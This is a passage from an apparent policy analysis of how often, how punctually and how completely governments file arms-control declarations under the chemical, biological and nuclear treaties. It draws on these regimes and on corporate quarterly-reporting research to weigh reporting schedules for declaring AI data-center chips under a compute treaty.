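Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match far better. Both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers for 2023, and only the receiver declared the other one. There are far fewer of these transfers, and both governments should have notified the OPCW of each one before they write their yearly reports. The figures for Schedules 2 and 3, by contrast, are totals for a whole year's trade.

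More frequent reports could worsen one kind of mismatch, which arises when a shipment leaves in one reporting period and arrives in the next. If shipments spend 30 days at sea and sailings are spread evenly over the year, about 8% arrive in a later year than they left, about a third in a later quarter, and nearly all in a later month. Chips usually travel by air, so fewer would be in transit at the end of a period. With a ten-day journey, the shares are about 3% for annual reports, 11% for quarterly reports and 33% for monthly reports. Negotiators could avoid most of the problem by asking for each shipment's dispatch date instead of a total for the period, as the Additional Protocol does for exports of nuclear equipment.

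Inspections find other gaps in declarations. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024, and in 108 cases the inspectors recommended that the government provide further information in its declarations. Declaration errors also led to three visits to plants that weren't open to inspection. Inspectors didn't record an uncertainty about compliance in any of the 200 inspections, so the omissions appear to have been mostly minor.

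Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons program was incomplete. It isn't counted in the figures above because it concerns weapons, not industry. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production facility, four research facilities and activities with six chemical agents. The OPCW's staff had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014, considered only seven resolved, and still could not call the declaration accurate and complete. No filing schedule would have prevented this, since Syria had many opportunities to correct the record.

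### Why governments file late or leave things out

The BWC's support unit has collected the most direct evidence, from the officials who prepare the returns. Besides the lack of legal powers already described, some said they had no staff to spare, had more urgent work, or had no arrangement for coordinating with other ministries. In a survey at the unit's 2024 workshop, 18% of respondents felt confident about the task, 39% said they had a basic knowledge of it but needed guidance, and 10% said they would need significant help.

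Some officials also said they didn't have enough time to finish by 15 April. Slow replies from others may be the reason, since an official who needs answers from a health ministry, a defense ministry and several laboratories can spend most of that time waiting.

The OPCW describes similar problems with chemical declarations, and it offers help to governments that have trouble identifying which activities to declare, collecting the data, or preparing and submitting the forms. Identifying activities and collecting data depend heavily on companies. Any of the roughly 350 organizations that Britain's authority contacts can delay it, and it can insist on an answer only because Parliament passed a law giving it that power. Many countries took years to pass such laws, and the OPCW's staff still report on national legislation every year, most recently in OPCW (2025), which covers the year to July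 2025.

Denmark, Ireland and Singapore are rich countries with capable administrations, yet each has repeatedly warned of difficulties or filed late, so poverty and inexperience can't be the whole explanation. The OPCW names these countries but doesn't publish their reasons.

A compute declaration would avoid some of these causes. The largest data centers belong to a small number of companies that already track their own chips closely, so a ministry would have far fewer people to ask. The legal problem would remain, because a government can't report serial numbers it has no power to collect. Most countries would need a new law before their first filing.

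### What has helped, and what happens to late filers

Both treaty bodies rely on reminders and training. The OPCW's staff write to every government each January, ahead of the March deadline. In 2024, they also raised the subject at four regional meetings and a series of courses and workshops. The OPCW also has a secure online channel for confidential declarations, which 41 states used for their reports on 2023 and 43 for 2024. Governments that use it don't have to deliver classified papers to The Hague by hand, but it can't speed up data collection, which probably takes most of the time.

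The BWC's support unit has trained 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022, and experts from 22 states have shared how they prepare their own returns. The number of states that have never filed fell sharply over roughly the same period. The unit picks states that ask for help or rarely file, so some may have been ready to start anyway. Even so, the BWC's experience is better evidence for practical help than the CWC's is for formal decisions, because late filing under the CWC stayed high for years after the 2007 decision.

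States that don't file on time face almost no penalty. The OPCW's staff send questions to states that have stopped filing, and publish the names of those that have filed, with the dates. The governing council then receives a status report. In March 2026 the council's only recorded response to the report for 2025 was to "note" it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). At the end of May 2025, Tonga was the only member that had still not sent its first declaration of industrial activity. The staff said they planned to continue working with it.

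The BWC's parties have even less leverage over states that don't file, since a missing return is not a violation. They would most naturally raise the matter at their yearly meeting, but the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) recorded that in December 2025 they could not even agree on a programme of work. They meet again from 14 to 16 December 2026.

The IAEA can deny lighter inspections to a government that leaves its declarations unfinished, so that government may have to accept more visits. The prospect of more visits is probably a better incentive than a mention in a council report, but there are no public figures on lateness, so nobody outside the agency can tell how well it works.

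| Declaration | States that file or should file | Latest on-time figure | How others find errors | What happens to late filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC yearly report | About 90 with activities to declare | 69 of 90, for 2024 | Matching trade figures, inspections | Reminders, published filing dates, a report to the council |
| CWC forecast, Schedules 2 and 3 | 37 with activities to declare | 35 of 37, for 2026 | Comparison with the later report, inspections | The same |
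| BWC return | All parties, voluntarily | 67 of the 102 received by August 2025 | No official process | Reminders and offers of training |
| Additional Protocol | 144 with a Protocol in force in June 2025 | No readily available count | Export reports, site visits, other information | Possibly more inspections |

### What late filing would do to a faster schedule

A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to a yearly report, but it matters more for a more frequent one because it is a larger share of the interval. The next table adds 35 days, the median delay among the late chemical reports, to the schedules from the last section. The ratios are again calculated on the assumption that capacity doubles every seven months.

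| Schedule | Oldest information, filed on time | Oldest information, 35 days late | True capacity ÷ declared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 90-day lag | 455 days | 490 days | 4.4, rising to 4.9 |
| Quarterly, 60-day lag | 152 days | 187 days | 1.6, rising to 1.8 |
| Monthly, 15-day lag | 46 days | 81 days | 1.16, rising to 1.30 |

Having four deadlines a year also makes a state more likely to miss at least one. If it has a 92% chance of meeting each deadline, and each is independent of the others, it has a 72% chance of meeting all four. In practice, a state that is late once is probably more likely to be late again, so punctual states would do better than this and the others worse.

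Neither point is a good argument for keeping to a yearly schedule. Even when a yearly report is filed on time, its information can become as old as that in a quarterly report filed 303 days late. Of the 90 states that reported on 2024, only Kuwait took longer than that.

Shortening the filing lag looks harder than shortening the interval. Of the 69 states that were on time for 2024, 34 finished filing in the last five days before the deadline. Only seven had filed by 1 March, within the 60 days that the Additional Protocol allows for export reports. Apart from Uzbekistan, which reported early, none had filed within the 33 days that a quarterly compute declaration would need to keep the declared figure within a factor of 1.5 of the true one. These governments had no reason to hurry, though, and some could surely have filed sooner.

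## What a "nothing new" return tells the reader

A government can meet every deadline and still send very little information. When a return is due, it can declare everything again, list only the changes, state that nothing has changed, or send nothing.

| What the government sends | Where a reader finds the current figures | What an overlooked change looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A full return | In the new return | A wrong figure, which the next count should correct |
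| Changes only | In the last full return, adjusted for every change since | A gap in the list |
| "Nothing new to declare" | In an earlier return | A false statement |
| Nothing | Nowhere, unless the reader assumes the old figures still hold | The same silence as when nothing has changed |

"Nothing new to declare" also differs from a nil declaration, in which a state reports that it has nothing to declare. A nil declaration is complete on its own, but the reader needs the earlier return to interpret "nothing new". For a flow, such as a quarter's exports, zero is a full answer. For a stock, such as ten plants that haven't changed since the last return, a government can report "nothing new" but not nil, because it still has the plants to declare.

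### The boxes on the BWC cover page

The cover page for BWC declarations, sometimes called Form 0, has nine rows, four of them for the different parts of Form A. In each row, an official can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", and with the second answer enters the year of the last declaration. If a form contains new information, the official leaves its row empty. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) reproduces the page and explains how to complete it.

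Officials should complete this page after going through every form, and write the same answer on the form itself. Otherwise, a blank form beside an empty row could mean that someone forgot it.

The year entered on a "nothing new" return may not lead the reader to the details. Suppose a government last described its vaccine plants in its return for 2019 and has ticked "nothing new" ever since. If its return for 2025 gives 2019 as the year of the last declaration, a reader can go straight to the list of plants. But an official might enter 2024, because the government filed a return for that year too. The reader would find only another tick there, and might have to open six old returns to reach the list.

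Two of the rows are confusing in themselves. Form B covers each year's unusual disease outbreaks, so a year without any should be marked "nothing to declare" whatever happened the year before, but the row still has a "nothing new" box. Part 1 of Form A has one section for maximum-containment laboratories and another for countries that have none, but they share a row, so a tick doesn't show which section the government means. The BWC Implementation Support Unit lists a 2018 proposal to make the page easier to use, but the parties haven't adopted it.

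### Did the boxes bring in more states?

The 1991 review conference added the boxes and made its other changes partly to increase participation. *An analysis of the BTWC's confidence-building measures* (2006; BTWC is another abbreviation for the BWC) calls the cover page a first step toward removing obstacles to reporting. The article's yearly counts allow a rough test of whether the changes worked.

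Governments sent 41 returns in 1991, before the boxes existed, then 38 in 1992 and 39 in 1993. Thirteen states filed for the first time in 1991, but only four to six did so in each of the next five years. The total reached 53 in 1996, but according to the article, states then expected the BWC to gain a verification system soon. New forms introduced at the same time as the boxes added work, which may have cancelled out any work the boxes saved. These figures show no surge in filing after the boxes were introduced, but they can't isolate the boxes' effect.

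Nobody appears to have published a count of how often governments tick either box, or a study of whether ticking one makes returns less accurate. Arguments about the quality of returns therefore rest on how the system works and on a few examples.

### Silence under the CWC

Under the CWC, a state with nothing to declare doesn't have to file. Some states send nil declarations anyway. The OPCW counted 14 for 2023, eight by the deadline and six later.

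The eight nil declarations that arrived on time didn't all cover the same subjects. The OPCW publishes filing dates under seven headings, and Luxembourg's declaration had entries under six of them. Afghanistan's had entries under four, covering its industrial sites but not its trade. Tajikistan's had only one, for the national totals of Schedule 3 chemicals, so it gave no evidence of whether the country had a Schedule 1 laboratory. The BWC's row-by-row layout is better here because it prompts an official to answer for each subject.

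Another 88 states declared activities for 2023. The CWC has 193 members, so 91 sent neither kind of declaration. These include the eight that OPCW staff contacted because they had declared activities for 2022. Such a country might have closed its last plant or dropped below a threshold, or its ministry might have forgotten to file. The OPCW can't tell which from the missing declaration alone. Its status report at the end of 2024, nine months after the deadline, included no answers from the eight.

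The staff could ask only because they had an earlier declaration for comparison. The other 83 states had presumably declared no activities for 2022 either, so their silence did not stand out. Most of them probably had nothing to declare. But some states that declared nothing still appeared in their trading partners' figures, so it is risky to assume that a silent state had nothing to declare.

The BWC's voluntary exchange has a stricter rule than the legally binding CWC. Each party is supposed to send a return every year, even if it only ticks boxes. Many don't, but a missing BWC return at least shows that a government hasn't done what the parties agreed, whereas a missing CWC declaration may break no rule.

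### Null reports and "No Changes" reports

According to a 2021 US Department of Energy summary of the Additional Protocol, a state sends a "null declaration" after a quarter without exports of specialized equipment, and also in May if nothing in its yearly declaration has changed. The quarterly one is a nil declaration, and the May one is a "nothing new" return. An IAEA analyst can use the nil declaration immediately, but has to read the "nothing new" return together with the state's earlier declarations.

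The accuracy of a null export report depends on companies reporting their exports. Under the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*, a draft US government guide for nuclear sites, an operator files an export report only if it has exported something. If no American company files for a quarter, the government can send the IAEA a null report, but it would be inferring from the lack of filings that nothing was exported. If a company forgot to report a shipment, the null report would be false and no one in government would know.

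Under the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*, an operator that has already declared a site must file an update by 31 January each year. If nothing has changed, it can send a single form, the No Changes Report (AP-Q). If anything has changed, it must complete all the forms in its first report again, including a separate one for each building. For a site with 40 buildings, that means at least 42 forms instead of one.

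This all-or-nothing rule helps readers because one change produces a complete and current set of forms. The site information form also has boxes for "new information", "information with changes" and "information with no changes", so readers can find the changes without comparing two documents line by line. But the rule also gives an operator with one small change a strong reason to decide that it doesn't count.

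The draft is also unclear about the period in which nothing may have changed. One passage lets an operator use the No Changes Report (AP-Q) if its most recently submitted report is still correct, but the table of deadlines requires that nothing changed during the year. Operators must also report changes within 30 days. An operator that adds a building in June and amends its report in July could therefore send a No Changes Report the following January under the first test but not under the second. The American draft rule on AI reporting had a similar problem with its affirmations of no activity.

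### The case for a short answer

The short form saves work for people who often have little time to fill in declarations. The American handbook estimated that all its reports, together with those under a companion rule, took about 129 respondents 3,357 hours a year, or 26 hours each. Replacing dozens of forms with one could save much of that time in a year with nothing new to report.

A "nothing new" return takes less work, which may also keep states filing. *BWC Confidence Building Measures* found that of the 128 states that sent their first BWC return in 2020 or earlier, 88 had filed in at least half the years since. The other 40 had filed in fewer than half. An official in one of those 40 countries who can't prepare a full return might still be able to tick boxes on a single page, and would maintain the habit of filing and the contacts in other ministries.

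A "nothing new" return also tells the reader far more than no return. By 2005, India had filed only one BWC return, in 1997, and *An analysis of the BTWC's confidence-building measures* asks whether readers should have assumed that the 1997 information was still valid eight years later. Ticking "nothing new" in 2005 would have answered that question.

A "nothing new" return can also be proved wrong, which is probably the best argument for having one. Suppose satellite images show a new hall opening at a declared data center in May. A government that sent nothing for that quarter could say it was still preparing its update, but one that reported no changes would have to explain the images.

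A reliable "nothing new" tick also helps people who read every return, because it shows them which comparisons with earlier years they can skip. *Confidence Building Measures* (Lentzos 2011), a paper that Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand submitted to the BWC's parties, describes one government that compares each year's declarations of high-containment laboratories and biodefense programs with earlier ones. As a result, it had raised questions with other governments on several occasions.

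### Where the short answer goes wrong

A "nothing new" tick looks the same whether or not anyone checked. The UN guide advises officials to write to other ministries every year, even if only to confirm that nothing needs amending, and then to go through last year's return form by form. These checks are most of the work, so an official who does them saves only some copying by ticking "nothing new", and would save far more by skipping them.

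Subjects that rarely change can still change quickly, even though they are tempting to skip. Governments declared six active smallpox vaccine plants in 1992, one in 2001 and five by 2003. An official used to ticking the "nothing new" box for vaccine plants could easily have missed the increase, which other governments would want to know about.

Errors also carry forward. If a government leaves a laboratory out of its return for 2019 and reports "nothing new" for the next six years, it repeats the mistake six times without anyone looking at the original list. Editing last year's text to make a full return, as several BWC delegations do, has the same weakness, but an official who sees the full list might notice that a laboratory is missing.

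The short form also shifts work from the government filing the return to the governments reading it. In 2010, 37 states opened the restricted website where governments could read each other's BWC returns. Suppose restating a form takes an official an hour, and finding the old version takes each of those 37 governments ten minutes. Ticking the box then saves one government an hour but adds more than six hours of work across its readers. Readers then had to download each return, print it and compare it by hand. The searchable platform that the BWC's support unit has since built should make this quicker.

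With lists of changes, readers also often can't tell whether new information replaces the old or adds to it. If a government declares one vaccine plant in 2001 and a different one in 2003, the first may have closed or may still be running. Complete yearly lists, like those the OPCW now receives for most organic chemical plants, avoid this problem.

More returns are therefore not always an improvement. The United States (2012) wanted more states to file BWC returns, but also wanted more of them to read and use the information. It warned that without further steps, even universal filing would be a "hollow, ceremonial accomplishment". That description would fit "nothing new" returns that nobody has checked or read.

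### One AI site over four quarters

The choice between full returns and lists of changes matters more for AI data centers, because their figures change often enough for mistakes to accumulate. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips at the start of 2027, and its government reports 60 days after each quarter ends.

Nothing changes in the first quarter. In the second, 8,000 chips arrive for a new hall, but the ministry never hears about them because the hall's manager isn't on its contact list. The ministry does learn that the operator removes 3,000 old chips in the third quarter and installs 10,000 new ones in the fourth.

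| Quarter | Chips at the site | Full return | Changes-only return | Running total from the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50,000 | 50,000 | Nothing new | 50,000 |
| Second | 58,000 | 50,000 | Nothing new | 50,000 |
| Third | 55,000 | 55,000 | 3,000 removed | 47,000 |
| Fourth | 65,000 | 65,000 | 10,000 added | 57,000 |

Both methods give the wrong figure for the second quarter. With full returns, the operator recounts all its chips for the third quarter, this time including the new hall, and so corrects the mistake. The wrong figure stands for 92 days, from 29 August to 29 November.

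With changes only, the government reports the third and fourth quarters accurately, yet the running total stays 8,000 too low. It would remain too low however carefully the government reported every later change. The error at any date is the sum of all the changes that the government has missed since the last full count:

true stock − running total = unreported arrivals − unreported removals

The chance of a mistake therefore grows with time. If a site makes 12 changes a year and its government has a 95% chance of reporting each one, the chance that it reports all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54%. After three years without a full count, the chance that it has reported every change falls to about 16%. Some mistakes might cancel out in the total, but a list of serial numbers would still be wrong.

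A yearly full return stops the errors from building up. If the government has to send one with its fourth-quarter report, due on 29 February 2028, the operator counts its chips and finds 65,000. The running total is 57,000, so the technical body can ask about the difference of 8,000. By then the wrong figure has stood for 184 days. If the ministry had missed a delivery in the first quarter instead, the error would have lasted 275 days, the longest possible under this schedule if everyone files on the deadline.

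The government could reveal the mistake sooner by adding the total number of chips at the site to each list of changes. In the third quarter, it would report 3,000 chips removed and a total of 55,000. The previous total was 50,000, so the new one should be 47,000, and a reader could spot the gap of 8,000 on 29 November. Reporting the total takes little extra work if the operator already tracks its chips in a database, and the government could still leave the full list of serial numbers for the yearly return.

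The yearly return is a useful check only if someone counts the chips again. If the ministry just adds up its own quarterly filings, it will report 57,000 chips, and the return will match the filings even if those filings missed some chips. The full count has to come from the operator's inventory of what is in the racks, including racks in halls whose managers the ministry has never contacted.

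## What company accounts show about reporting more often

The reporting intervals in the three treaty regimes have hardly changed since negotiators set them, so nobody can compare the same governments before and after a switch to faster reporting. Researchers have been able to make that comparison for companies in the United States and Britain. American public companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly accounts between 1950 and 1970, and Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. The research is in dispute again because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wants to make quarterly reports optional.

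### The American system

Companies file three quarterly reports a year and cover the last quarter in their annual report, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

| Report | What it covers | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K | The full year | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | Full audit |
| Form 10-Q | Each of the first three quarters | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends | Lighter review by an accountant |
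| Form 8-K | A listed event | Usually four business days after the event | Usually none |
| Form 10-S (proposed) | The first half of the year | 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends | Lighter review by an accountant |

Larger companies have shorter deadlines. Senior executives must certify each quarterly report, and the New York Stock Exchange starts delinquency proceedings against a listed company that files late.

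Form 8-K is the corporate version of an event-driven notice. It covers events that matter to investors, such as a default on a debt. One study of 2,108 companies found that the average company files six to eight a year.

Form 8-K dates from 1936, but its deadline used to be much longer. In 1970 companies had to file it within 10 days of the end of the month in which an event happened, so an event on 1 March could go unreported until 10 April. The Wheat Report, a 1969 review for the SEC, concluded that a regular quarterly report would be more useful than these irregular notices. The SEC introduced Form 10-Q the following year, replacing a half-yearly form that contained little more than sales and profits.

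### The proposal to go back to half-yearly reports

On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Form 10-S would require the same information. Companies would choose once a year by ticking a box on their annual report, and quarterly reporting would remain the default. About 6,000 companies would have the choice.

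Switching from quarterly to half-yearly reports would make the latest available accounts noticeably older. For a large company with a December year end, the longest wait is now between the third-quarter report and the yearly one, by the end of which the latest figures are 152 days old. With half-yearly reports, they would be 244 days old.

The SEC expects companies to save money, spend less management time on paperwork and reveal less to competitors. It hopes the lighter burden will encourage more companies to go public. It also argues that investors depend less on quarterly reports than they did in 1970, because companies now report more events on Form 8-K, and do so within days.

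The SEC acknowledges a weakness in that last argument. A company has to file a Form 8-K with its quarterly results only if it announces them, so a company that stops announcing results has none to file. Steinberg (2026), a former SEC attorney who opposes the proposal, argues in a letter, *File Number S7-2026-15*, that if the SEC goes ahead, it should at least add more events to Form 8-K. The drafters of a compute treaty would face the same trade-off. The longer the interval between regular reports, the more events need their own notice.

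Investor groups mostly oppose less frequent company reporting. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that three of them warned it would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients. SBAI, a standards body for hedge funds and similar investors, says frequent reports help reveal misconduct and emerging risks. In a survey of 2,500 analysts cited by XBRL US (2026), 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones.

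Companies are more favorable to half-yearly reporting. In a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq stock exchange, 75% of 183 listed companies thought it would benefit them or their investors. An advisory council on company audits also supports the aim of simplifying the rules, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ACC Comment Letter to the SEC* (2026).

The public response was unusually large. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), which comes from a campaign against the change, reports more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. Detailed letters may be more evenly split. The C. Aubrey Smith Center's *Comment letter analyses* (2026) examined a small, early sample in May, the first 310 letters, and found that 89% objected, but only 40% of the 30 most substantive ones did.

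The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported four professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The commissioners must vote again before a final rule can take effect, according to Accounting Today's *SEC semiannual reporting proposal clears White House review*.

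### What each extra report costs

The SEC estimates that a Form 10-Q takes a company about 135 hours of staff time and $27,000 in outside fees, or $110,000 in all. It assumes that a half-yearly report would take 20% more work:

three quarterly reports: 3 × $110,000 = $330,000

one half-yearly report: 1.2 × $110,000 = $132,000

saving: $198,000 a year

On these assumptions, most of the cost of a report is fixed, and doubling the period it covers adds only a fifth to the cost. A compute declaration would probably be similar, because counting the chips in a building takes about as long whether the last count was three months ago or a year ago. Reporting four times as often would then cost nearly four times as much, unless operators automated the count.

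The estimate is an average, and costs vary widely between companies. In the Nasdaq survey, 151 companies put the cost of a quarter's reporting at $334,698 on average, but the median was $75,000 and the highest answer was $7 million. Nasdaq gave no details of who had replied, and companies with large bills may have been more willing to answer.

Studies of auditors' fees give firmer evidence on one part of the cost. Canadian companies can choose whether to have an auditor review their quarterly accounts. Bédard and Courteau (2015) found that companies that chose reviews paid 18% more in yearly audit fees, or about 6% for each of the three reviews. In Israel, Bar-Hava (2021) found that fees fell by 16% at small companies that switched from quarterly to half-yearly accounts.

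Companies could save less than the SEC estimates, because lenders often require quarterly accounts even when the regulator doesn't. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, expect many companies that choose half-yearly reports to keep publishing quarterly results, at least at first. XBRL US objects that the SEC estimated companies' savings in dollars but not investors' losses.

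### American companies before 1970

American companies began reporting more often at different times, some by choice and some because the rules changed. Researchers can therefore compare companies that had switched with those that had not yet.

Using data from 1950 to 1970, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) compared how investment changed at companies that began reporting more often with the change over the same years at companies whose reporting stayed the same. Investment at companies that began reporting more often fell, relative to the other companies, by an amount they call economically large. They concluded that the most likely cause was short-termism, in which managers who have to show results every few months cut spending that would pay off only years later.

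Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) studied nearly the same period, 1951 to 1973, and found that companies that reported more often had a smaller gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell their shares. This gap tends to widen when some traders know more than others. Investors also accepted a lower return for holding the shares, which made it cheaper for these companies to raise money. The results were similar for just the companies that the rules had forced to change how often they reported.

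Both findings can be true, because frequent accounts can reassure investors while making managers more cautious. Cheaper funding should encourage a company to invest more, so if both studies are right, the pressure on managers outweighed that effect.

A third study, by Butler and colleagues (2007), is harder to reconcile with the second. It used 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973 to measure how quickly share prices reflected a company's earnings. Prices responded faster at companies that had chosen to report more often, but showed no significant improvement at companies that had to switch in 1970. Companies that volunteer may differ from the rest, for instance because they have good news to share or are already improving their accounting, so their results can make frequent reporting look more useful than it is.

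Fu, Kraft and Zhang found that more frequent reporting lowered trading costs and investors' required returns when it was compulsory, but they did not measure how fast prices moved. The SEC cautions against applying any of these results to today's markets, which have far more professional investors and much faster technology.

### Britain from 2007 to 2014

Britain is a more recent test. It began requiring quarterly reporting in 2007 and later dropped the requirement. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that quarterly reporting had no statistically significant effect on how much British companies invested. The number of analysts following those companies rose after 2007.

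The requirement to report quarterly ended in 2014, but fewer than 10% of companies had stopped by the end of 2015. Those that stopped and published nothing between half-yearly reports lost some analyst coverage. However, companies that few analysts followed may have been the most likely to stop, so it is hard to tell which caused which.

The British study did not find the fall in investment seen in America, but the two requirements were very different. A British company only had to describe important events and its general financial position, and many gave no sales or earnings figures. Managers who don't publish a quarterly profit have little reason to chase a quarterly profit target. The British study is therefore good evidence that a light quarterly update does little harm, but weak evidence about the effects of full quarterly accounts.

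Results from elsewhere are also mixed. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies overproduced more and cut more optional spending when they had to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports. Both can raise short-term profits. Kajüter and colleagues (2019) compared companies on either side of a threshold for compulsory quarterly reporting in Singapore. The requirement reduced the value of smaller companies without clearly improving investors' information, but the study found no sign of short-term thinking. The harm may have come simply from the cost of the reports.

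Studies agree more about how reporting frequency affects outsiders' knowledge. Filip and colleagues (2024) found that analysts in 49 countries made smaller forecasting errors where quarterly reports were compulsory. Stoumbos (2023) found that the gap between better- and worse-informed investors grows steadily after each earnings announcement, then shrinks at the next one.

### Why governments would behave differently

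A company has an interest in reporting often, because investors may charge it less for capital and analysts may follow it more closely. This probably explains why so many British companies kept reporting often after they were free to stop. A government that declares its AI data centers gets no such benefit, and its rivals are the most attentive readers of what it declares. If a treaty let each government choose its own interval, many would probably choose the longest.

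The SEC recognizes a milder form of this problem. One company's accounts also help investors value its competitors, but the company has little reason to consider that benefit, so it may report less than would be best for the market. A company that chooses quarterly reports can't convince investors it will continue, because it could choose differently next year. Both problems would be worse among rival states, which is a good argument for a single compulsory interval.

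Companies also face checks that few treaties have. Outside accountants examine the figures, executives sign them, and the reports are public, so short sellers and journalists can look for mistakes. Compute declarations might be secret, with only a small technical staff to read them. More frequent reports would be less useful if that staff couldn't review them in time.

### Short-termism and the timing of deliveries

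The strongest objection to quarterly accounts is that they distort managers' decisions. In a 2005 survey of 400 executives by Graham and colleagues, 78% said they would sacrifice at least a little long-term value to make earnings look smoother. Chip counts seem unlikely to have this effect, because a country has no shares for investors to sell when the count is lower than expected.

Reporting dates could still affect when operators install chips. An operator that wanted a low figure could postpone a delivery until just after the date the declaration covers. If a government declares its chips once a year, as of 31 December, a shipment that arrives on 2 January is missing from its figures until the following year's declaration. With quarterly declarations, the shipment would be missing only until the next quarter's. Frequent reporting may encourage manipulation by companies, but it would make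 delaying chip deliveries less rewarding.

### Cost, errors and leaks

The evidence on reporting costs applies more directly to AI data centers. The US Commerce Department expected its abandoned AI notices to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which would cost about $3.1 million at the SEC's rate of $616 an hour. Filing once a year might cut this to about $0.8 million if the work per filing stayed the same. The difference is trivial for companies building gigawatt data centers. It would matter much more under a treaty with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, because every university and small firm with a modest cluster would have to prepare the same forms.

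Reporting more often could make errors more or less common. Companies complain of having too little time to close their books each quarter, and rushed work leads to mistakes. But the accounting firm Marcum told the SEC in 2019 that quarterly deadlines keep finance departments vigilant, and that reporting every six months would make errors and fraud more likely. Auditors who see the books less often may also take longer to notice a problem. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish how the error rate changes with reporting frequency.

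American company accounts are also a precedent for combining quarterly chip totals with a full yearly count. Accountants review the first three quarterly reports only lightly and do a full audit of the yearly report.

The most serious concern is leaks, since companies worry that competitors will learn from their quarterly figures. Half-yearly figures reveal less about timing. For example, a report of 8,000 new chips in six months doesn't show whether they arrived in January or June. The SEC expects half-yearly reporting to protect a company only where less precise timing or a three-month delay makes the figures less useful to a competitor.

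How much secrecy a data center would gain from less frequent reporting would depend on what is reported. Satellites already reveal large buildings, so delaying an address by three months protects very little. The chips inside are more sensitive, and plans are more sensitive still. But it is forecasts that reveal plans, and a treaty could require those at any frequency. Form 10-Q mostly covers what has already happened. A government worried about revealing its plans might therefore accept quarterly reports on installed chips more readily than a yearly forecast.

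Satellites also give some readers an advantage over others. Katona and colleagues (2025) found that when sophisticated investors gained access to satellite images of retailers, the gap between them and other investors widened around the retailers' financial reports. There was little sign that share prices reflected the news any sooner. Governments with good satellites would have a similar advantage between compute declarations, so frequent declarations would matter most to countries without satellites of their own.

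### What cloud companies already publish

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which own many of the largest AI data centers, already report to American investors every quarter. Their accounts show their spending on property and equipment, and executives usually discuss data-center spending when they announce results. They may keep doing so even if the SEC adopts its proposal. In 2024, larger companies issued earnings releases with 92% of their periodic filings, compared with 56% for smaller ones, and Cohen and colleagues expect small companies to be more likely to give up quarterly disclosure altogether.

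These figures help estimate how fast a company is expanding, but they don't list its sites. Suppose a company reports spending $20 billion in a quarter. If between 40% and 60% of this went on AI chips and their servers, at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, it bought between 160,000 and 400,000 chips. The accounts wouldn't show which chips they were or where they went. Some might be in another country, and others might not be installed yet.

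The total can also mix data centers with unrelated spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. A company that rents computing capacity may show little equipment of its own, and a company that buys servers may pay for them months before or after it switches them on.

Form 8-K doesn't fill these gaps, because it is meant to report what matters to investors. For a company spending $100 billion a year on data centers, a new $500 million cluster is 0.5% of that spending. The company's lawyers could reasonably decide that investors don't need a separate notice, even if the cluster were far above a treaty's threshold.

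Companies occasionally reveal more, as SpaceX did for its two Colossus sites, though it gave only a combined figure for their power. Many owners publish much less. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange, and the SEC exempts most foreign companies from its quarterly reporting rule.

A treaty body could still use the accounts to test a declaration. If the company in the example told its government that it had installed only 50,000 chips that quarter, the treaty's staff could ask where the other 110,000 or more had gone. They might be at a site abroad, or their delivery might have been late. But the company would have trouble changing the spending figure to match its declaration, because it has already reported that figure to investors and auditors will check it at the end of the year.
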